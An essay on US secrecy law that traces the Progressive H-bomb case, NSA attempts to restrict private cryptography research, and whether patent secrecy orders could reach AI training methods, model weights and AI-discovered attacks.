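Howard Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. In 1978 Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. He spent six months reading published material, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, with the Energy Department's permission. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents, although someone may have inadvertently revealed classified details to him. Morland and Day hoped that explaining how the bomb worked would weaken the secrecy around nuclear policy and help bring about disarmament.

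The editors sent drafts to outside readers. One copy reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the magazine not to publish and then forwarded the draft to the Energy Department. The editors also sent the article to the department themselves. It arrived on February 27, 1979, with a letter asking officials to check its technical accuracy, according to the judge's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979).

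Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. On March 2 an assistant secretary offered to help the magazine rewrite those passages. Five days later its lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued on March 8. The only federal judge in Madison, a friend of the magazine, withdrew, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order on March 9.

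Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign agreements limiting what they could write. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had read. The defendants therefore could not see some of the most important evidence about their article.

### The scientists disagree

The main factual dispute was whether the article revealed anything new. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics and the government's leading scientific witness, stated that the design concepts in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew them. According to another affidavit, excerpted in the magazine's printed selection *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the article contained "a significant amount of information" that was properly secret. The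 selection's first extract on the government's side comes from a witness who admitted to having no scientific training.

Theodore Postol, an expert for the magazine who worked at the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory, said that any competent physicist could derive the same information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the department's Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's claims. His support mattered because none of the magazine's other experts had direct knowledge of weapon design.

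Judge Warren decided the matter on written statements and the lawyers' arguments, without hearing the experts questioned. That was a questionable choice, since the experts disagreed about a fact on which the case largely depended, and cross-examination might have shown which of them was right. He also declined to appoint a panel of independent experts, because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had.

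### Warren's reasoning

On March 26 Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. Even where the information was public, he thought selecting and combining it took skill, so a reader could not easily have done the same. He did not consider the article a set of instructions, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the weapon sooner, and he noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

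He then compared the consequences of a wrong decision. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but the error could be corrected later. Wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He called this difference the "disparity of risk."

Warren gave several reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not control the case. Those documents were history, the government had not convincingly shown that publishing them was dangerous, and no statute had authorized an injunction. The Atomic Energy Act did authorize one, though Warren said he would have granted it even without a statute. He read the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data as covering magazine articles. Three days earlier, Goodale (1979) had argued in *'Born Classified'* that it did not. Goodale, an executive of the New York Times Company, pointed out that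 the Espionage Act uses "publish" in some sections and "communicate" in others, so Congress knew the difference. He thought the Atomic Energy Act followed the same pattern.

Before issuing the order, Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. He gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. The *Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) that the magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, said its editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights. Warren said he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid a case that might "establish a dangerous precedent."

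The injunction is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon Papers test, which requires harm to be almost certain and immediate. Warren found that publication "could" help a country move faster and "could" materially reduce the time it needed, and he concluded from this that the damage would be direct and immediate. But a country that saved a year or two would still need large factories, many scientists and a government that wanted the weapon. In effect, he accepted a smaller probability of harm because the possible harm was so great. That is a reasonable way to think about catastrophes, and the Pentagon Papers test is a poor guide to a small chance of an enormous disaster. But the reasoning has no obvious limit, because a government lawyer can link many kinds of technical writing to a remote possibility of mass killing.

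The comparison of risks also depends on the injunction keeping the information secret. If other countries could get it elsewhere, the injunction would restrict the magazine's speech without protecting anyone.

### The reports on the library shelves

While the injunction was in force, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a government weapons report on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos laboratory. Officials had declassified it and a second report by mistake, and they had been available to the public for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the two reports revealed the three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Newspaper and magazine articles published after the injunction also touched on the subject. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

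On June 15, 1979, in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren refused to lift the injunction. He called the new articles speculative and held that the mistaken release of the reports had not put them in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports. Since the government normally has the burden of justifying a prior restraint, that uncertainty should arguably have counted against the injunction.

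The precedents Warren cited were also weak support. A 1975 decision held that classified information does not become public without official disclosure, but it concerned former officials who had signed secrecy agreements, which Morland had not. Its rule might even have helped the magazine, because the government itself had released the reports. The other two were lawsuits seeking the release of government documents. A court can reasonably refuse to make the government repeat a disclosure without letting it stop others from publishing the same information.

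### How the case ended

The government's lawsuit helped confirm that the article was right. Officials normally decline to comment on published accounts of weapon designs, but the Defense Secretary stated in a public affidavit that Morland had described the basic principles correctly. Four scientists at Argonne complained about such disclosures in an April letter to Senator John Glenn. The Energy Department classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it in full in June despite a court order.

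Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to Senator Charles Percy. His letter described the design, which he said he had worked out from public sources, and accused several government scientists of leaking secrets. The government obtained a restraining order to keep *The Daily Californian* from printing the letter. Another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it on September 16, 1979.

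The government dropped both cases as moot. Hansen had not seen Morland's article, and his version of the design was less accurate. If Morland's article was dangerous because it was accurate and complete, as the government argued, Hansen's letter should not have made the case moot. Officials may have concluded that the secret was out, but ending the case also let them avoid an appeal they could have lost. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) on October 1, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

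When the government moved to end the case, it asked Judge Warren to protect its secret filings, some of which it called more sensitive than the article itself, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report on the case. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the sealed papers. Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone, but he refused to order it to pay any of the magazine's costs of about $250,000.

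### What the ruling is worth as precedent

The ruling has little authority. Warren was a trial judge, so no other court has to follow his decision. He granted only a preliminary injunction, for which the government had to show a reasonable likelihood of winning, and there was never a final judgment. No higher court reviewed his reasoning. But he refused in 1980 to remove his orders from the record, so government lawyers can still cite the opinion.

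Even as a persuasive example, the opinion is better authority for stopping disclosures that a court finds extremely dangerous than for treating a whole subject as secret. The House Committee on Government Operations observed that Judge Warren never expressly discussed whether information can be born classified, though it thought he had arguably accepted the idea. He held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad as applied to this article, and he based the injunction on a finding of grave harm. A judge could accept this reasoning and still refuse to block an article about the cost of reactor fuel, which falls within the same definition.

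### Arguments for and against the doctrine

The main argument for the doctrine is that one disclosure of a weapon design could contribute to millions of deaths, and a court cannot undo it. In June 1980 the Energy Department told Congress that the doctrine was as vital in an era of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. An example from 1940 supports the broader point that private research can be worth hiding. Before the government had any controls, physicists in the United States agreed to withhold sensitive papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that the German program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. But because the physicists acted voluntarily, the example is weaker evidence that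 the government needs to compel secrecy.

Supporters of the born secret rule can also point out that few weapon designs have leaked. The decisive idea behind the hydrogen bomb dates from 1951, and in 1979 Warren could find no correct public account of the American design. Ordinary classification probably explains most of this, however, because nearly everyone who knew the design worked for the government or its contractors and had agreed to keep it secret. The born secret rule adds protection only against disclosure by outsiders. By 1979, four other countries had also built hydrogen bombs.

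It is also uncertain whether the 1979 publications did any harm. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but experts dispute the claims, and there is no sign that either country needed the published information.

Critics object mainly that the rule applies even to people who have thought of something for themselves. Goodale wrote that every invention combines facts that are already public, so a ban on new combinations is a ban on invention. In "Born Secret", part of the *Cardozo Law Review* symposium *Weapons of Mass Destruction, National Security, and a Free Press* (2005), Morland compared the doctrine to a permanent gag order on nuclear ideas and described it as the only area of American law that makes it illegal to discuss information already in public view. The second claim is a little too strong, because an inventor under a strict secrecy order may also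 have to stay silent about something that others have published, until the agency agrees to lift the order. Unlike such an order, which applies to a particular invention, the born secret rule covers a whole field without notifying anyone.

The rule also gives poor notice. *The Progressive* argued that ordinary people cannot know what counts as Restricted Data, because that depends partly on what officials have declassified. The law softens this by requiring that a person have "reason to believe" the data will cause harm, but a careful scientist may still stay silent to be safe. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told Congress that the law could not work because public material cannot be made secret again. He favored excluding information that was already widely known, whether or not an official had declassified it. That reform seems sensible, but it would not resolve the hardest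 case, in which a private person discovers something dangerous that nobody else has published.

### Enforcement against private people

The government has seldom gone to court over privately generated Restricted Data. The table gives the main episodes, which come largely from Quist.

| Date | Private party | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | *Scientific American* | Asked for cuts to an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb | The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies |
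| Mid-to-late 1960s | Four companies studying gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium | Asked them to stop their research | They complied |
| 1979 | *The Progressive* | Obtained an injunction | The government dropped the case |
| 1979 | *The Daily Californian* | Obtained restraining orders | The government dropped the case |
| 2001 | Developers of a laser method for separating isotopes | Declared some of their information Restricted Data | First use of a 1998 rule on private information |

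In about 2002, Quist called *The Progressive* the only case in which the government had sued a private party that refused to comply. That overlooks the suit against the Berkeley newspaper, which the Energy Department cited to Congress in 1980. The government has mostly relied on requests, and private parties have mostly agreed. The centrifuge companies had special reason to agree, because they held government permits giving them access to Restricted Data. At the 1980 hearings, Representative Paul McCloskey asked a department lawyer, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true."

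Since the 1998 rule, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. This fits awkwardly with the Act, which makes such information secret without any decision. The rule cannot amend the statute, but it gives private researchers some protection, because a senior official must examine the particular information and take responsibility for restricting it. In this respect, the department now handles private nuclear ideas more as the patent system handles inventions, by deciding on each one. Anyone proposing the born secret rule as a model for AI would have to choose between the Act's automatic secrecy and the department's case-by-case decisions on private work.

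## Secrecy and private cryptography research since the 1970s

The born secret rule covers a field in which nearly all the experts worked for the government or its contractors. Much the same was true of cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, until the 1970s, when researchers at universities and companies began to publish methods that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted to keep secret. The agency tried secrecy orders, control of research grants, a draft statute and voluntary review, while export law restricted encryption products and software. Over about 25 years these efforts may have slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they did not stop it. The episode is the fullest test of whether the government can impose secrecy on a privately developed technology made mostly of ideas and software.

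### How cryptography left the government

According to a declassified internal NSA history, Lloyd's Bank asked IBM in 1971 how to secure transactions from a cash dispenser, and IBM sent it a cipher called Lucifer. The government also wanted to protect its own computers, and in July 1977 it adopted a modified version of the IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES scrambles a message with a key, a secret string of bits that the sender and receiver share. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the cipher has to try every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. The NSA helped IBM strengthen DES against other attacks but tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, so trying every key took 256 times as much work as the NSA had wanted, but only 1/256 as much as it would have with a 64-bit key.

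Users of DES still had to exchange a key in advance. In November 1976 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a method that avoids this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the other key can read it.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a practical method of public-key encryption, now called RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A patient person can work out by hand that 3,233 is 53 times 61, but nobody had a practical way to recover two primes of 100 digits or more from their product.

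According to the NSA history, government cryptologists had discovered this method five years earlier and still regarded it as secret. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's application for a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), but the wording was so general that the agency missed the threat. Secrecy could not stop outsiders from discovering the method independently.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium with papers on cryptography. He warned that cryptography fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for weapons. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's director, Meyer claimed that the institute and its authors might also be prosecuted under the laws on atomic secrets and classified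 information.

Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that he had written on his own initiative. That is probably true, but the NSA's history shows that the agency was considering the same use of the export rules at the time, partly at Meyer's urging.

Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. Schwartz told him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay any fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. On October 10, 1977, the two students stood on stage at Cornell University while Hellman presented their papers. The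 government took no action.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

That same month, inventors filed two patent applications that the NSA would try to suppress. One was for George Davida's cipher device, which protected computers from intruders. The other was for the Phasorphone, an inexpensive telephone and radio scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller. The dates come mainly from the House Committee on Government Operations.

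| | Davida's cipher device | Phasorphone |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | October 1977 | October 20, 1977 |
| Secrecy order | April 21, 1978 | On or about the same day |
| Who decided at the NSA | Middle managers | The director, Bobby Inman |
| End of the order | June 15, 1978 | October 11, 1978 |
| Duration | 55 days | Just under six months |

Davida learned of his order by telephone, within earshot of students waiting in his office. The order required him to report the names of people who had seen the material. But the department's secretary may have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had included some of the work in a grant proposal. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked the work.

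Werner Baum, the chancellor of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, wrote to the NSF's director for help. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* reported the order, and the *New York Times* picked up the story. The university's patent foundation never petitioned the Patent Office. Its counsel, Howard W. Bremer, attributed the end of what was evidently this order to the university administration's efforts (*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, 1978).

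Inman told *Science* that the order had been a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. The House committee did not accept a middle manager's mistake as an excuse, since the Act makes the head of the agency responsible. It also questioned whether the NSA should have been involved. The NSF had supported Davida's research, and in the committee's view only the agency with a property interest in an invention may ask for an order on it. If the grant gave the government such an interest, the NSA had no right to make the request.

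Inman approved the Phasorphone order himself after a review, which makes it harder to dismiss as a clerical mistake. *NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, an internal article that LWN's *Security quote of the week* (2021) dates to spring 1996, describes the arguments. A reader quoted part of it in a comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021). The agency's research and communications security staff both opposed an order. Howard Rosenblum, a deputy director, argued that the scrambler used well-known techniques for spreading a signal across many frequencies, and that it was too late "to try to close the door." The operations staff wanted secrecy, and Inman sided with them because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security.

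Nicolai accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy, and the inventors took their story to *Science*, which published it on September 8, 1978. Senator Warren Magnuson asked the Secretary of Commerce to give the inventors a hearing. They never got one, but *Reason* reported that the NSA soon decided the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived." The patent was issued in February 1980. Inman remarked that the order had helped market the scrambler, since buyers could assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

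After these cases, the NSA requested an order only if a board of its most senior employees agreed. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. By then the Act played almost no part in the NSA's dealings with current cryptographic research.

### Inman's call for controls

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and indicated that he would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's. In a speech in January 1979 he complained that inventors could avoid a secrecy order by publishing first. He mainly feared that foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and replace them, and that published research might expose the principles behind American code machines.

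His proposal would have restricted only "a central core of critical cryptologic information." The government would have had to justify each restriction and get a court's approval, and it would have promptly compensated anyone who lost money. As written, the proposal would have protected researchers better than the Invention Secrecy Act protects inventors.

The NSA's lawyers had drafted a bill, the Cryptologic Information Protection Act, that would have created a board that could restrict sensitive material for up to five years. It set penalties of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival," because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified.

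The agency had more leverage over research grants. In 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund that part itself. Inman told *Science* that the proposal looked ideal for his agency to support. But he had also written to the NSF that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982). Adleman refused NSA money because he feared the agency would classify his work.

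The NSF approved his grant that December on the condition that he show the agency any potentially classifiable results before publishing and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same condition in Rivest's grant and negotiated different wording. A scientist could avoid these terms by finding other funding, but few universities could easily replace federal grants.

### Voluntary review

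In 1980 the American Council on Education, with NSF money, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They had no security clearances, so they had to take it on trust that the danger was real. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, without committing themselves to recommending it.

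The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy and partly because researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. In 1981 it recommended that authors send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain any proposed changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice.

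Davida wrote the only dissent. He argued that basic cryptography research was hard to separate from practical systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, which did not happen.

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, thought that two had implications for national security, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field then produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share of authors must have cooperated. No later count seems to be public, but the NSA's history also records that reviewers asked for very few changes, and that the agency once helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA.

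The low number of objections suggests that review did little harm to research, but also that it kept very little secret. The NSA was dissatisfied because a "blockbuster" paper could reach a journal's reviewers before the agency had read it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

### Encryption software in court

The export rules lasted longer because they applied to software and equipment as well as scholarship. Officials treated encryption programs as munitions, and in the 1990s they treated posting one on the internet as an export.

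Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish his paper and source code for an encryption method called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license, and officials told him that Snuffle was a munition. He sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton had meanwhile moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and Patel ruled against those as well in August 1997.

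In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules made them seek permission before publishing, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the prompt court review that *Freedman* requires. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to operate a computer.

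The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion in September 1999 and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. The opinion is therefore not a precedent, although people still often cite it as one.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce officials said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a license to export the code electronically. A district judge ruled for the government in 1998. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

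However, the Sixth Circuit did not apply the strict test for prior restraints. Since code also makes computers do things, the court would have let the government regulate it if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rules would directly reduce it. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed this test, because they had just changed. *Junger* is still binding in four states, but neither case left an appellate precedent holding that encryption licensing was unconstitutional.

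Under the 2000 rules, companies could sell encryption of any strength to nongovernment customers in most countries after a one-time review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government, and in 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for most published code. The rules still exist, but they no longer prevent ordinary publication.

### Why control failed

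The export rules restricted information that was easy to copy. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a printed textbook on cryptography but refused to let him export a disk with source code from the same book, even though a foreign reader could type in the code from the book. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP, released in 1991, soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges.

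Davida had anticipated this problem in 1980, when he told Congress that microprocessors could turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. Inman conceded at the same hearing that policing ideas would be "extraordinarily difficult" and would not work unless researchers agreed to it.

Foreign supply weakened the controls further. The DES algorithm was public, so companies abroad could build it into their own products. The NSA's history cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries. American companies could reasonably complain that the rules cost them sales without denying foreign customers the technology. Banks and, later, internet businesses also needed encryption, which gave the NSA powerful domestic opponents.

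These failures are more striking because cryptography was in some ways easy to control. Wallerstein pointed out in 1982 that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and that the agency reviewing their papers understood the subject. He thought the government would find it far harder to judge individual papers in other fields.

### What the NSA gained

Any delay was valuable to the NSA because code equipment stays in service for decades. In 1982 the agency was designing machines to last until 2030 and still used some machines built shortly after the Second World War. Publishing the principles behind a machine could shorten its life by many years.

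Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had projected. He attributed the slow adoption mainly to a lack of demand outside governments, not to secrecy orders or the review of papers. His account is therefore weak evidence that those controls delayed adoption.

The NSA probably gained more from its influence over DES. In 1976 critics estimated that a machine costing about $9 million could find one of the standard's 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. A well-funded intelligence agency could presumably have built one much earlier, although the NSA has not disclosed what it could read. The short key also left American banks and companies less secure.

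Inman later changed his mind about that trade-off. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly researchers could supply encryption strong enough to protect American companies as well as the government.

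## Whether a secrecy order can reach an AI system

A secrecy order can reach an AI system only through a patent application. Under 35 U.S.C. § 181, the harm to national security must come from disclosing an invention "by the publication of an application or by the granting of a patent." If nobody files an application, the Commissioner for Patents has nothing to refer to a defense agency. The NSA faced the same limit in the 1970s, when it could use secrecy orders only against cryptographers who applied for patents, and most published their work instead. Technical data in other forms, such as journal articles and computer software, falls under export law, according to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991).

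The table applies this rule to five examples.

| Example | Could a secrecy order cover it? |
|---|---|
| A new training method in a US patent application | Yes |
| The same method kept as a trade secret | No |
| Model weights | Almost never directly, though an order on the model's design could block their release |
| A capability that emerges in a trained model | No, though an order could cover a particular way of using it |
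| The attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July 2026 | Only if Anthropic had applied for a patent before publishing |

### A training method in a patent application

Suppose Alder, a hypothetical company in San Francisco, finds a way to train a language model with a tenth of the usual computing power. It paid for the research itself and has filed a patent application. Section 181 does not exclude software. A defense agency could argue that the method would let a foreign military build a powerful model with far fewer chips. If the agency asked for a secrecy order on that ground, the Commissioner would have to issue one.

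If the Defense Department considered the method classifiable, Alder would probably receive a Type III order and could not explain the method even to new engineers without permission. Standard orders also cover unpublished details of the invention, so Alder could not freely discuss the refinements it had left out of its application.

But the Act punishes disclosure, not use. Engineers who already knew the method could keep training models with it, and Alder could sell access to those models as long as customers could not work out the method from them. A rival that found the method independently and had not heard of the order could publish it without committing a crime.

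An order could also come too late. Google filed a provisional patent application on the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, on May 23, 2017. Its researchers posted their paper on the design 20 days later, on June 12. To keep the design secret, the Patent Office would have had to screen the application, refer it and receive an agency's decision within those 20 days.

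### The same method as a trade secret

If Alder files no patent application, no agency can ask for a secrecy order. The Invention Secrecy Act does not require inventors to report their inventions, as nuclear inventors must.

Alder is keeping the method confidential, but this gives the government less control than a secrecy order would. Alder can publish the method next year, or share it with a foreign partner if export law allows. It does not have to protect the method to military standards, and the government may never learn that it exists.

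### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. They are probably what a government would most want to keep secret, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. A patent application doesn't need to include them, since it only has to explain how to make and use the invention. Printed at 5,000 to a page, the weights of a model with 100 billion of them would fill 20 million pages. Weights would also be hard to patent on their own, because the Federal Circuit held in *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014) that data in non-physical form cannot be patented.

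If Alder's training method were under a secrecy order, an agency might argue that the order also bars releasing the weights of a model trained with the method, because that would disclose the invention. That argument is weak if outsiders can't work out the method from the weights, and they usually can't recover much of it.

The argument is much stronger for a new network design. People who download a model need to know its design to run it, so a secrecy order on the design would in practice stop Alder from releasing the weights openly. Alder could still run the model on its own computers and sell access.

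### A capability that emerges in training

Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). This kind of ability is a property of the trained model, and a company has no reason to describe it in a patent application as a separate invention.

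But a company might apply for a patent on a way of using the ability. An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold, software that let the model propose and test ideas for attacking the widely used cipher AES. The model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES. If Anthropic had applied for a patent on the scaffold and received a secrecy order, it would have had to keep the scaffold secret. The model would still have had the ability, and customers could have built their own scaffolds.

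Even a broad secrecy order would be a poor way to prevent misuse of an AI system. The order controls who may learn how an invention works, but people with access to a model can misuse its capabilities without knowing how it works.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no system in use.

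This is close to the kind of research that worried the NSA in the 1970s. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its findings to US government and industry partners. It then published the full method with working code. The announcement does not mention a patent application. Without one, the government could read the findings early but could not use the Act to stop their publication.

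If Anthropic had filed a patent application first, the NSA could have asked for a secrecy order even though the patent office might well have rejected the application. Mathematical procedures are hard to patent, and the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave it project management advice, so Anthropic might have struggled to name an inventor. A secrecy order does not require a patentable invention or a human inventor, but compensation under the Act does, so the company could have had to stay silent with no right to payment.

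The need for a human inventor also limits the Act's future use. If AI systems make more discoveries with little human help, companies will be able to patent fewer of them and will have less reason to show them to the Patent Office.

Anthropic could still apply for a patent within a year of publishing, but a secrecy order could no longer keep the work secret. The company itself has raised the harder question of what researchers should do when a model finds an attack on a system that people rely on. The Act would let the government intervene only if the finder sought a patent.

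### What AI companies patent

Leading AI companies do apply for patents, so the Act is relevant to them. Google has patented basic techniques, including the transformer. OpenAI's early patents, granted in 2024, cover features such as inserting text into a document and generating images from descriptions, and the company has said it will use its patents only defensively. In September 2025 a Patent Office panel overturned a ruling that a Google DeepMind training method was too abstract to patent, which makes applying for patents on such methods more attractive.

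Companies also keep much of their work secret. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce because rivals train their models privately, and the patent owner cannot see which methods they use. The most sensitive methods are therefore probably the least likely to appear in patent applications.

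No secrecy order on an AI or machine-learning application seems to be publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because recipients must stay silent and the Patent Office does not report orders by technology. No published source links the 2024 jump in orders to AI either. Secrecy orders have covered software before, however. According to Sabing Lee's 1997 law review article on the Act, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders in 1991, in fields that included semiconductors and software.

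The screening lists give only limited evidence of whether a secrecy order can reach an AI system. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971) has a group headed "Computers", as does the 2009 version. The list can change without public notice. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5535.02* (2010), a directive on patent reviews, the department periodically updates it with technologies that its branches ask to see. Machine learning may already be on it. Even if it isn't, an AI system that picks out targets would probably match the groups for weapons and for locating objects.

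An agency would have more trouble justifying an order meant only to preserve an American company's commercial lead. In 2012, at Congress's direction, the Patent Office considered extending secrecy orders to inventions important to "economic security", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”* (2012). Section 181 still mentions only national security, but an agency could describe a lead in AI as a military advantage.

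### Whether orders would push companies toward secrecy

At present the risk of an order is too small to affect most decisions about patents. If AI patent applications received secrecy orders at the general rate of about one in 5,900, a company filing 200 applications a year could expect one order about every 30 years. At twenty times that rate, it could expect one about every 18 months.

Companies would probably respond to that by moving their patenting out of the affected fields, as those in Gross's wartime study did. The wartime companies may have kept inventions secret or turned to other research, and either would have left the Patent Office with fewer applications to screen. AI companies could move away from patents more easily, since they already protect much of their work as trade secrets and can sell access to a model without handing it over.

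Some developers would still want patents, because a patent can deter lawsuits by other patent owners and is useful against a rival that hires away the researchers who know a method. But a wave of orders would probably push the largest developers further toward trade secrecy. University researchers and companies that release their models openly would have a reason to publish before filing. That would be worse for the government than trade secrecy, because the method would be public before any agency had seen it.

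### An earlier proposal for biotechnology

*A Proactive Solution to the Inherent Dangers of Biotechnology* (Parrett, 2001) proposed a similar extension, using the Act to restrict the disclosure of patents on threatening biotechnology. The idea is attractive because Congress would not have to pass a new law, and the phrase "national security" is broad enough to cover a dangerous virus. Patents also matter more in biotechnology than in AI, because a drug company can rarely rely on secrecy alone. It must disclose a great deal about its product to regulators, and competitors can copy the drug once it is on sale.

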